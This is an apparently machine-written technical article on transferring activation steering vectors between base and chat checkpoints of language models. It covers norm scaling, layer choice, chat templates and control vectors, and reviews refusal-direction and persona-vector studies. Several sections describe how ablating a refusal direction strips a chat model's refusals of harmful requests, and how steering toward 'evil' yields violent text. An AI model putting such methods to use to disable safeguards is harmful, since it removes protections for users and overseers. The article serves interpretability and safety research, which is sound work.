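# Moving activation vectors between model checkpoints: how norms, layers and chat templates can fake or hide transfer

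## What it means to move an activation vector between checkpoints

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Training sets the billions of weights the model uses to make predictions, and a checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point during training. Developers generally train in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. Post-training then turns the base model into a chat model, usually through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example conversations, direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, often with rewards that a program can verify (RLVR).

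Some developers publish the checkpoints in between, which lets researchers investigate whether post-training built the mechanism behind a behaviour or only changed when a mechanism already in the base model operates. One test is to take a direction from the activations of one checkpoint, the source, add it to the activations of another, the target, and see how the behaviour changes. When one checkpoint descends from the other, both normally have the same architecture, so the vector has the right number of entries to be added. But it may not mean the same thing in both checkpoints, and the test can indicate transfer where there is none or miss transfer that exists.

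### Activations, layers and chat templates

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which several of the experiments use, has 32 layers and holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector for that vocabulary entry. Each layer adds two updates to it, one from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and one from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Because layers only add to the stream, a vector inserted at layer 12 stays in the sum through to the output unless later layers add something that cancels it.

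In the typical design, which *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes, attention and the feed-forward network each receive a normalized copy of the stream, rescaled to a standard size, while the stream itself keeps its own length. That length, at a given layer and token, is the activation norm. A vector of length 10 added at right angles to a stream of length 20 turns the stream by about 27 degrees. If the stream has length 200, the same vector turns it by only about 3 degrees, and after normalization the next layer gets almost the same input as before.

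Chat models also expect their input in a fixed format, the chat template. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives a generic example in which a request for the health benefits of yoga reaches the model as one string: a marker that opens the user's turn, the request, a marker that closes the user's turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model writes its answer after the last marker. The markers are often special tokens, which are reserved entries in the vocabulary, and a base model may never have trained on them.

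### Building a direction, adding it, removing it, reading it

The usual way to get a direction is a difference of means. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream h at every layer, at each template token after the instruction. At each of those places they computed

v = (mean of h over harmful instructions) − (mean of h over harmless instructions).

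Both sets consist of English instructions in the same template, so these shared features cancel out and only the differences between the sets remain, including accidental ones. This gives one candidate vector per layer and token position, and the final vector was the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts.

The vector becomes a steering vector when someone adds it to the model's activations while the model generates text. At the chosen layer, the activation h becomes h + c·v, where v is the vector and c is the steering coefficient. Arditi and colleagues used c = 1 at one layer and at every token, and chat models began to refuse harmless requests, including a question about yoga that one model said could involve dangerous information.

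Directional ablation removes the direction of v from the activation h instead of adding v to it. Let u be v rescaled to length 1. The dot product u·h measures how far h extends along u, so replacing h with h − (u·h)u leaves no component in that direction. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token, and refusals of harmful requests dropped steeply. Ablation has no coefficient, so a difference in activation norms between checkpoints can't make it too strong or too weak. But it can only remove a behaviour that the target checkpoint already shows.

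A linear probe computes the same dot product, u·h, and classifies the text by the result without changing the activation. A direction that detects a concept well can still fail to control it. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads that line up with examples of a concept but suppress the concept when researchers add them. If a probe from a base model still classifies correctly on the chat model, the information is still there, but the chat model may not use it.

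### What a successful transfer is supposed to show

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran both kinds of test on truthfulness. They gave Llama-3.1-8B four worked examples and then a statement, such as one placing a city in a country, which the model had to label TRUE or FALSE. They computed a truthfulness direction as the difference between mean activations on true and false statements at the last token of the prompt. After doing this for the base model, an SFT checkpoint and Meta's instruct model, they moved the base model's direction to the same layer of the other two without a learned mapping, which is called direct transfer. They compared it with each target's own direction, the native vector.

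On statements about cities, the instruct model's native probe classified 94.7% correctly and the base model's probe 95.9%. For steering, Du and colleagues measured the fraction of the largest possible increase that was achieved. The score is (P′ − P)/(1 − P), where P and P′ are the averages of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) on false statements before and after steering, so 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete flip. The native vector scored 0.88 and the transferred one 0.90. Across six datasets and both targets, the two scores never differed by more than 0.04.

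If a source vector changes the target's behaviour as the native vector does, and nothing else accounts for the change, we can infer that the target still represents and uses that direction, and that post-training left that part of the mechanism in place.

Adding the vector shows only that the target's later layers respond when the direction is present, not that the target's own activations move along that direction when it produces the behaviour unaided. A probe can show whether natural activations vary along the direction. Ablation gives stronger evidence because it removes the direction and checks whether the behaviour disappears too. A transfer claim supported by all three methods is much stronger than one supported by addition alone, but it still depends mostly on ruling out other explanations for the change.

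### When success means little

The crudest problem is steering so strongly that the target checkpoint stops mattering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the coefficient grows without limit, the model's output stops depending on the prompt and converges to the words that the normalized steering vector promotes. In their experiments, a very strong "joy" vector made words like "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" the most likely next tokens. A judge that scores text for joy might well count that as success, but it would show only that the vector points toward certain words in the vocabulary. Checkpoints of one model may share that association even if the mechanism has changed between them.

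Moderate pushes can mislead too, because random vectors can also change behaviour. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Their real vector moved the behaviour score by 4.23. They compared it with 320 random directions, each scaled to change the model's predictions on neutral prompts by the same amount as the real vector. One in twenty moved the score by 2.35 or more, over half of the real effect. Without such a comparison, a researcher who got that result from a transferred vector would probably call the transfer a partial success.

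Changing the prompt can change a base model's behavior without any vector. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied what they call caving, where a model drops a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. They gave the Llama-3.1-8B base model, in a chat template, questions on which a chat model caves. It chose the hinted answer 22% of the time. With eight generic dialogue turns before the question, and still no vector, it did so 69% of the time. If a researcher adds a vector and also changes the prompt, the resulting behavior may therefore come from the prompt.

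The last problem is harder to spot because the vector does have a specific effect, but not the intended one. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, in which A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". Tested with the same lettering, the vectors favoured the intended answer by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. The researchers then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors, so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". The push toward the old letter was still 3.00, but the push toward the intended meaning was −0.33, so much of the apparent steering toward a judgment was steering toward a letter.

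A similar worry applies to the truthfulness result. Du and colleagues took their direction at the last token before the model outputs TRUE or FALSE, and scored it by the probabilities of those two words. A direction that only represented being about to output TRUE would score well on that test in all three checkpoints. The checkpoints would still share that direction, but this would be less interesting than a shared representation of truth. Swapping the answer words between extraction and test would help distinguish the two.

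### When failure means little

A failed transfer is at least as hard to interpret as a successful one, because the test works only if many things are right at once.

The added vector may be too small. A coefficient that suits the source can be negligible in a target with a larger activation norm. Keeping the relative coefficient constant corrects for this, as *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* does (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026). The relative coefficient is the size of the added vector as a fraction of the target's own activation norm. Even with this correction, a comparison at a single strength is weak evidence, because it can test the native vector near its peak effect and the transferred vector well before or after it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the probability of most individual words rises to a peak and then falls as steering strength increases,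 and that the peak's position varies from prompt to prompt.

The vector may be added at the wrong layer. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, searched every layer of four chat models to find where steering worked best. The best layers were 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, roughly 40% of the way up, and 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, roughly two thirds. Checkpoints of one model should differ less than these unrelated models do, so using the same layer number is a sensible first guess at the layer correspondence, the rule that matches each source layer to the target layer with the same function. It is still a guess, because further training can shift a computation to an earlier or later layer, and the useful range of layers is narrow.

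The target model may handle the prompt's format badly. Gupta and colleagues found this, again with the Llama-3.1-8B base model. In plain text, it answered 48% of the questions correctly without a hint, then caved on 77% of those when the hint was added. In the chat template, it answered only 3% correctly, eleven questions in all, and caved on none of them. The base model already had the habit of caving, but a researcher who tested it only in the chat template would wrongly conclude that post-training creates the habit. This is why Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoid system prompts (the instructions that set up a chat model's role) when they extract vectors from base models. Instead, they describe a character called Alex in the third person and let the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do.

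A difference of means can also miss a concept that is present. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a layer may encode a concept nonlinearly, in which case no single direction between two averages will steer it, though other methods might. The target checkpoint may also have kept the mechanism but moved it to different coordinates. Some researchers then fit a map from source activations to target activations and apply it to the vector, which raises the question of how much the map itself contributes to the result.

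### The comparisons that make a result readable

A transfer test needs, at minimum, a baseline of unsteered output from the same target checkpoint on the same prompts. Subtracting the unsteered score from the steered score removes the prompt's own effect. The native vector, extracted from the target itself, provides a scale for judging the remaining difference. If the native vector also barely changes the target's output, we can't conclude anything about transfer from a transferred vector's failure.

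A random vector of equal norm tests whether any push of that size would have the same effect. It is a weaker control than it seems, partly because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost exactly perpendicular to any given direction. Luo and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between their random vectors and the real one (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) and found a standard deviation of 0.014. Vectors of equal length can also disturb the model by widely different amounts, because later layers respond to some directions far more than to others. For small pushes, the change in the model's predictions on unrelated text, which Luo and colleagues measure by KL divergence, is about ½c²·vᵀFv, where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the output is to each direction. A fairer control would match the random vector to the real one on this change instead of on length.

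The label-shuffled vector is meant to be a stricter control. It uses the same texts and procedure, but a coin flip for each contrasting pair decides which member counts as positive. Shuffling doesn't always destroy the direction, though. If every pair differs mainly along one common axis, adding the differences with random signs gives a shorter vector along that axis, pointing in either direction, and rescaling restores its length. In Luo and colleagues' data, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 beat the real vector's effect, and all four had cosines above 0.8. A real vector may therefore work and still fail to beat this control.

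Raj compared real vectors with random and shuffled ones in 109 settings. The real vectors shifted the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, and the controls shifted it by close to zero. But shuffled vectors point backwards as often as forwards, so their average effect would be near zero even if each one had a sizeable effect, which makes the spread more informative than the mean. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found effects 3 to 10 times larger for real persona vectors than for random or shuffled ones. They used three draws of each control, which is enough to rule out that pushing the activations in any direction has the same effect, but too few to show much about the spread.

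When a behaviour consists of answering "yes", a vector might produce it simply by making the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a control for this in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no" to, and the rate of "yes" did not rise.

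### Why cosine similarity does not replace the test

The evidence is against comparing checkpoints only by the cosine between the vectors extracted from each, though this would save a lot of work. A high cosine does not reliably show that the vector was preserved, nor a low one that it was replaced.

Low cosines can go with working transfer. The earliest persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract have a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, and they still steer later checkpoints. (By the standard of random vectors, 0.3 is of course enormous.)

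A high cosine between two vectors does not guarantee that they will have similar effects. Gupta and colleagues took the average difference between the SFT checkpoint's activations and the base model's on multiple-choice prompts without hints, and added it to the base model at layer 12. Caving rose from 18% to 87%, while a random vector of about the same norm left it at 18%. Two related vectors had smaller effects. One came from placing dialogue turns before the prompt, and it had a cosine of 0.64 with the original at that layer and produced 53% caving. The other was the same SFT-minus-base difference measured on ordinary prompts instead of multiple-choice ones, and it had a slightly higher cosine of about 0.70 but produced only 28% caving.

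Raj took 1,176 measurements, each time steering one behaviour and recording the effect on another in the same model. The rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.29, but it fell to 0.04 when both were taken as absolute values. Cosine therefore gave some information about which way a behaviour would move, but almost none about how far.

The likely reason is that cosine weights every dimension equally, while the rest of the network does not. Gao and colleagues isolated the part of their vectors that lay in the few directions to which the answer letters were most sensitive. That part held 15.4% of the squared length, but adding it alone reproduced 96.3% of the push toward the old letter. The remainder still has a cosine of 0.92 with the original vector.

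## Refusal directions moved between base and chat models

During post-training, developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that base models do not refuse such requests. But when they ran four base models on harmful and harmless instructions, only the activations on harmful ones aligned with the refusal direction from the matching chat model. The direction seemed to exist before post-training, but it was unclear whether it could affect a base model's behaviour.

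Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, steered base models with refusal directions from both base and chat checkpoints. Later work on refusal followed their approach, but Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, had already moved vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model to the chat model. They used questions with two possible answers, A and B, and took the difference in activations at the answer letter. Vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, changed which letter the chat model chose, most strongly at layers 10 to 15.

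The base vector's effect on the choice of letter is weak evidence about refusal itself, because even the chat model's own refusal vector did not change its average refusal rating in free text. GPT-4 scored it at 4.62 on a ten-point scale with and without steering. The layer result is also uncertain. Panickssery and colleagues used the same multiplier at every layer although activation norms grow with depth, and they acknowledge that this could distort the comparison between layers.

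### Steering three base models

Kissane and colleagues paired Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B with their official chat versions, and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B with Vicuna 7B, a chat model trained from it. In each checkpoint, they computed a difference of mean activations from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then steered the base model with either its own direction or the chat model's. For addition, they multiplied the vector by a tunable coefficient and added it at every token, but only at the layer it came from. For ablation, they followed Arditi and colleagues.

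The test set was 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase like "I cannot" or "As an AI". Without steering, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests on average and the chat models 90%. The base models refused only 3% of harmless requests. With a refusal vector added, the base models refused over 88% of the harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones as well. In Qwen and Gemma, ablation removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. Kissane and colleagues concluded that, for these two models, chat training had strengthened a mechanism that was already there.

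The refusals of harmless requests are better evidence for this than the 88% refusal rate on harmful ones. A base model that already refuses half of the harmful requests may need only a small push to refuse most of the others, and many vectors might provide it. This is a less likely explanation for the harmless requests, since the model starts out refusing only 3% of them. Still, the study describes no random or shuffled vectors as controls, and a tunable coefficient makes it easy to find a strength at which a vector has some effect. Both problems are smaller for the ablation result, because ablation needs no coefficient and removing a random direction from thousands of dimensions should usually change very little.

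### How the prompt sets the refusal rate

Only the prompt can show a base model that it should answer as an assistant, and the three base models needed different prompts. The Qwen base model worked normally with the official chat template. The Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense with its template, because a template's markers can mean little to a model that never trained on them. Kissane and colleagues got usable answers from it after they renamed the answering role from "model" to "assistant" and put colons after the role names. For LLaMA 1, they used Vicuna's template without its system prompt, which describes an AI assistant who gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", so that the base model could not pick up the role from that description.

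A follow-up test in the comments under the post showed how much the choice of prompt matters. It used Pythia 12B, an open model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. With plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels, Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. Adding Vicuna's two-sentence system prompt raised this to 100%, although in many cases Pythia claimed not to understand the request or not to be able to do it. That is an increase of 87 percentage points, compared with about 40 from the steering vectors in the main experiment.

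A base model's refusal rate therefore depends on the prompt. The 48% is an average over three models with three different prompts, and a system prompt might have brought it close to the chat models' 90%. Du and colleagues measured 21% for the Llama-3.1-8B base model with plain role labels, and *SafeEvo* (2026) reports 15% to 48% for several base models. We can't use these figures to compare how much the models learned about refusing during pretraining unless the prompts match. The gap between 48% and 90% also doesn't measure how much refusal post-training added, since part of it may come from the chat model performing its role without a description.

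The prompt also determines which transfer test can work. If the unsteered refusal rate is 13%, ablation can remove hardly any refusals, and if it is already 100%, addition can't raise it. To run both tests on one base model, a researcher needs a prompt that gives a rate in the middle, and must keep that prompt fixed.

### Where addition worked and ablation failed

LLaMA 1, the base model, refused about half of the harmful requests without intervention, so refusals could either rise or fall. Adding a refusal direction increased them, but ablation did not remove the refusals the model already produced. In Vicuna, ablating Vicuna's own direction removed refusals, but ablating the direction from LLaMA 1 did not.

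LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations. Steering LLaMA 1 with its own direction often produced what Kissane and colleagues call an "incompetent refusal", a reply that the model doesn't understand the request or can't do it. If they had only tested adding the direction, they would have had a third case of successful steering and little reason to think that LLaMA 1 worked differently from Qwen and Gemma.

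Adding the refusal vector and ablating its direction can give different results because only addition depends on a coefficient. An activation h can be written as a·u + w, where u is the unit vector along the refusal direction and w is the part of h outside that direction. Adding the refusal vector v with coefficient c changes h to (a + c‖v‖)·u + w, where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Ablation removes a·u and leaves w.

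If the target's activations are ten times as long as the source's, a and w are ten times larger but c‖v‖ is not. Someone then has to choose a new c, and a failure may just mean a bad choice. Ablation leaves a w that is ten times as long, but normalization removes that factor. Ablation also uses only u, so the length of v has no effect.

Addition and ablation also test different things, so a difference in their results is informative. If addition works and ablation fails, the later layers respond to the direction, but the model's own refusals must come at least partly from something else. If ablation works and addition fails, the model uses the direction, and addition probably failed because the vector was added at the wrong strength or layer.

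Ablation also disturbs the model less than addition does, since it removes only each activation's component along u, while addition shifts all activations equally. Arditi and colleagues compared ablating the refusal direction with subtracting the refusal vector in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Both lowered the refusal score to 0.01, but subtraction raised the model's prediction error on its own answers to harmless instructions from 0.195 to 0.441, while ablation raised it only to 0.213.

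### The same diagnostic from base to chat

Du and colleagues ran both tests the other way, moving the refusal direction from base to chat, with a coefficient of 1. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused under ablation and of harmless requests refused under addition.

| Target | Harmful, unsteered | Own direction ablated | Base direction ablated | Harmless, unsteered | Own vector added | Base vector added |
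|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B SFT | 99 | 79 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 98 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B chat | 98 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 75 | 9 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 85 | 4 | 13 | 3 | 68 | 27 |

They concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. The results for Llama Instruct and Gemma support this. Adding the base vector would not have been enough to show it, because the vector might have been too short for the chat model. But ablating the base direction also barely reduced refusals, while ablating the native direction removed almost all of them. The base vector therefore mostly misses the direction these chat models use to refuse.

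Qwen looks different to me than it did to Du and colleagues, who count it as another failure.

Ablating the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as far as the native direction did. Adding it raised refusals to 27%, compared with 68% for the native vector. This pattern is expected if the direction survived post-training but the added vector was too weak. Testing a few larger coefficients would show whether the vector was too weak.

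The SFT checkpoint seems to repeat the LLaMA 1 result, since adding the transferred direction worked and ablating it did nothing. But the failed ablation is weak evidence about transfer, because ablating the checkpoint's own direction only lowered refusals from 99% to 79%. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO may have made the Instruct model harder to push toward refusal than the SFT model. Their comparison can't establish this, because the SFT checkpoint comes from a separate project, Tülu 3, and Meta's Instruct model was not trained from it. The comparison does show that two separately post-trained models can share a refusal direction. Ablating the SFT direction in the Instruct model reduced refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made the model refuse 98% of harmless requests.

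Both studies tested Gemma 2 9B, with opposite results. Kissane and colleagues successfully steered the base model with refusal directions, but in the other study the base model's direction failed in the chat model. One possible reason is that the chat model refuses nearly every harmful request, so its difference of means captures refusal as well as harmfulness. The base model refuses only some of them, so its difference of means may capture mostly the harmful subject matter. The base model could then respond to the chat vector even though its own vector is a poor guide to how the chat model refuses.

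The two tests can also disagree without any transfer. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, extracted a refusal direction in each of five chat models and tested it in the same model. In Qwen3-14B, adding the direction made the model refuse benign requests, but ablating it made the model refuse harmful requests more often. They had chosen the layer where the average activations for harmful and benign prompts were furthest apart, and in four of the five models that layer's direction failed a standard check for side effects on harmless prompts. A poorly chosen direction may explain the result. Either way, a researcher should check that the target model's own direction passes both tests there before attributing a disagreement to post-training.

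### Why LLaMA 1 might differ

Kissane and colleagues first suspected that the base models' refusals came from pretraining data. LLaMA 1's web text dates from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The later Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 may have been trained on text containing ChatGPT's refusals, which would explain why these base models often refuse in a chatbot's words. Some developers also put chat-like material into pretraining on purpose. The technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, says its pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of harmful web pages rewritten as dialogues in which an assistant declines and explains why. A model trained on such data is still usually called a base model, but its refusals don't show that refusal emerges from ordinary web text.

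ChatGPT output in the training data can't be necessary for refusal, though, because Pythia refused and was trained on the Pile, which is older than ChatGPT. Such text may still affect the form of refusals and how cleanly a single direction controls them. But LLaMA 1 and Pythia are also weak models that sometimes repeat the instruction or write nonsense, so low capability could explain the same results. Training one model twice, with and without chatbot text, would separate the two explanations.

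Alternatively, LLaMA 1 may have several mechanisms for refusing, so that ablating one direction leaves the others working. Sentences like "I don't know how to do that" are common online, and a base model could learn them separately from moral objections. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this some support from chat models, where it found separate directions for different categories of refusal that reach their full effect at different strengths. But something about harmful requests must trigger even the refusals phrased as inability, because the three base models refused only 3% of harmless requests on average. Even if LLaMA 1 produced all of those refusals, its own rate would be about 9%, against roughly half for harmful requests.

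The most direct explanation for the failed ablation would be that LLaMA 1 has several routes to refusal, possibly because of its training data or limited ability.

### What keyword scoring counts

Keyword scoring can fail to distinguish incompetent refusals from moral objections. Du and colleagues' list of refusal phrases includes "I don't" and "I am not", so an answer that opens with "I don't understand" counts as a refusal. Two vectors can therefore get equal scores while producing different behaviour. Keyword scoring can also miss refusals. Kissane and colleagues expected this for some refusals by base models, which word them more freely, so they read completions as a check.

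The larger concern for transfer is that a vector might mainly promote the opening words. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that the refusal direction in a small chat model, OLMo-2 1B Instruct, partly reflects training on the first token of refusals, which is often the same across examples. If a vector from such a model makes a base model begin with "I'm sorry", the scorer records a refusal whatever comes next, and the base model will probably continue with a refusal because that usually follows those words. This would be a real effect of the vector, but a shallower one than a shared mechanism for deciding what to refuse.

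Gupta, Saha and colleagues avoid part of the problem by having a language model judge each answer together with the request. They first screen for repetitive or garbled text and don't interpret a condition if at least a quarter of its outputs are repetitive or garbled. For base models, it would help if the judge recorded moral and incompetent refusals separately.

### How much of the mechanism persists

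Later studies all find something related to refusal in base models, but they differ on how much of it the chat model inherits. *SafeEvo* reports the strongest evidence for a refusal mechanism in base models. It isolates small sets of components, under 1% of the parameters, that refuse every harmful request in a new test set when they run alone. Removing them from the base model reduces its refusals to zero. This ablation doesn't require refusal to lie along a single direction, so it might succeed in a model like LLaMA 1, where directional ablation failed.

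Evidence from the OLMo models, whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints, points more toward post-training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusal directions in the OLMo-3-7B base and instruct models and found a cosine of 0.155. This is low, though above 0.070, a value that random directions with similar statistics rarely exceed. The cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, so the base direction was not gradually approaching the instruct model's. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that post-training largely builds the refusal direction anew. A low cosine can't establish that, as the early persona vectors showed. The directions also come from a chat-template token, which the base model may process differently for reasons unrelated to refusal.

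In OLMo-2 1B, Labunets found that the base model rarely refused and that ablating its refusal direction had almost no effect. After SFT, the model refused nearly all of the harmful requests and ablation had a clear effect, which grew after DPO. The refusal directions hardly changed from SFT onward. The base result is less informative than it looks because there were few refusals to remove, and a different prompt might have produced more.

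A direction can also persist after the behaviour weakens. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines 138 models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points, but harmfulness could still be read from the activations. A probe that transfers from a base model to a chat model may therefore show only that both models encode whether a request is harmful, which is much less surprising than a shared way of refusing such requests.

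Whether a refusal direction transfers from a base model to a chat model probably depends on the post-training as well as on the base model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained each of three base models in three ways: with SFT, with SFT on written safety reasoning, and with ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Every method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. In all three models, the SFT and ORPO directions were closer to each other than to the direction from safety-reasoning training. A base vector that fails in one chat model might therefore work in another trained from the same base.

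## Persona vectors across OLMo-3 pretraining, and the growth of activation norms

Most of the refusal experiments compared a finished base model with a finished chat model, so they don't show when in pretraining a usable direction first appears. Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied this question using four character traits. They extracted vectors from checkpoints throughout OLMo-3-7B's pretraining and added them to the chat models that its developers later trained from it. Because activation norms differ so much between these checkpoints, they scaled each added vector to the receiving model's activation norm, and the reliability of their comparisons depends on how well that correction works.

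### Extracting a trait from a base model

The 17 checkpoints run from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of training, and 11 of them come from the first 3.5%. The traits are evil (wanting to harm or manipulate people), sycophancy, impoliteness and humor.

For each trait, the researchers wrote five pairs of opposite descriptions of a character named Alex. In one pair, Alex either sets out to cause harm or follows a strong ethical compass. They combined each description with the openings of 20 everyday situations, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet, and let the model continue the sentence. GPT-4.1-mini scored every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and, separately, for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 50 on both. The vector is the difference in mean activations between the continuations of the two opposite descriptions, averaged over the tokens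 the model wrote.

A checkpoint can't yield an evil vector until it can write a coherent evil sentence, even if it already has the direction. The first usable vectors appeared at about 0.22% of pretraining, so the directions may have formed earlier.

To test a vector, Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 new situations that didn't describe Alex's character, sampled ten continuations of each, and subtracted the unsteered trait score from the steered one. Steering already had a clear effect at 21 billion tokens. In one example where Alex has to deal with business competitors, the unsteered model wrote that he would produce things nobody else could, while the steered model wrote that he decided to kill his competitors. The judge scored the steered continuation at 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence. Humour came much more slowly and was barely steerable in OLMo-3 even at the end of pretraining.

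The random and label-shuffled controls support this part of the study well. The researchers ran them at five checkpoints with the same layer and push length, and the controls had effects 3 to 10 times smaller than the real vectors. For sycophancy, the controls lowered the score in eight of ten combinations of checkpoint and control type, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points. But all of these tests steered a checkpoint with its own vector, and the study had no matching control for vectors moved into a chat model.

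### Early vectors in the later models

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested transfer by adding each checkpoint's vector to the final base model and to its SFT, DPO and RLVR descendants. Even early vectors raised trait scores in the finished chat model, and vectors from later checkpoints generally raised them more. Comparing vectors from different checkpoints partly makes up for the missing controls. All the vectors for a trait were added at the same length, so the differences between their effects must come from their directions.

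The cosine between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining is only about 0.3, but this probably exaggerates how much the model's representation changed, because each checkpoint generated its own extraction texts. For example, the share of evil continuations involving sadism grew early in pretraining, so the early and late evil vectors average over somewhat different kinds of evil.

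The vectors also depend on the extraction format. At the final base checkpoint, the researchers also extracted evil vectors from dialogues and short stories. The vectors from the three formats had pairwise cosines below 0.5, even though they all came from the same checkpoint. Yet the story vector raised evil in dialogues by 25.5 points, more than the 18.8 from the dialogue vector. Changing the judge made little difference, since vectors built with a different judge had cosines of at least 0.93 with the originals. To separate changes in the model from changes in the texts, one could run every checkpoint on the same fixed set of continuations.

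Post-training changed how strongly the vectors worked. SFT weakened only the impoliteness vector, DPO weakened the evil and sycophancy vectors, and RLVR had little further effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

The evil vector became more effective at the SFT stage, which the paper attributes to easier extraction from instruction-tuned models. Easier extraction could explain the result for a vector extracted from the SFT model itself, but it can't explain the same rise for transferred vectors, which all came from base checkpoints. Their rise must come from a change in the target model or in the prompt.

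The prompts differed between the final base model, which continued sentences about Alex, and the chat models, which answered in their native chat format. An early comparison in *Represented but misread* (2026) had a similar mismatch, with a chat template for the SFT model and a plain prompt for the base model, and it suggested that SFT had reversed the way the model used a direction. The reversal disappeared when both models were given the same plain prompt. The change from base to SFT in the persona study is therefore hard to interpret. The drop at DPO is more trustworthy because the models before and after it both used the chat format.

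Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 checkpoints of Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model. Vectors from the first available checkpoint, at 210 billion tokens (1.4% of pretraining), already transferred to the instruct model. The effects were generally larger than in OLMo-3, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the Apertus instruct model.

### Pushing two models equally hard

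The correction for norms follows from what a layer receives. Take an activation h and add a push of length s along a unit vector u. Let ĥ be h rescaled to length 1. Then

h + s·u = ‖h‖ · (ĥ + (s/‖h‖)·u).

If the next layer normalizes its input, the factor ‖h‖ in front cancels. The result then depends on the original direction ĥ and the ratio s/‖h‖, which is the relative coefficient c, but not on s alone. Two models therefore get the same relative push only when c is the same in both.

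To apply this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the individual norm ‖h‖ with μ, the average activation norm at the chosen layer of the model they were steering. They set the length of the push to c·μ and used v/‖v‖ as the unit vector, which gives

h → h + c·μ·v/‖v‖.

Suppose activations in the source model have a norm of 20, and a unit vector works well there with a coefficient of 8. The added vector is 40% as long as the activation and, if the two are at right angles, turns the activation by about 22 degrees. In a target model with a norm of 60, the same added vector is only 13% as long as the activation and turns it by about 8 degrees. A researcher might see almost no effect and conclude that post-training had removed the mechanism, when the target needed a coefficient of 24 to restore the 40% ratio.

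The reverse error is at least as bad. Copying a coefficient of 24, tuned in the model with norm 60, to the model with norm 20 gives a dose of 120% of the activation's norm, which turns the activation by about 50 degrees. The output will often be incoherent, but a judge may still find the trait in it. In one of the study's examples, the steered model advised killing people and then drifted into describing an unrelated shooting. The response scored 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence. The judge's instructions for the trait score were to consider only the trait, so an overdose could look like successful transfer if that score is the only measure.

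*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) gives independent evidence that direction matters more than length for the meaning of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity in seven models. Probes given only the direction did about as well as those given the full activation, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. But when steering was very strong, letting the activation's length grow by 20% gave more fluent text than holding it fixed.

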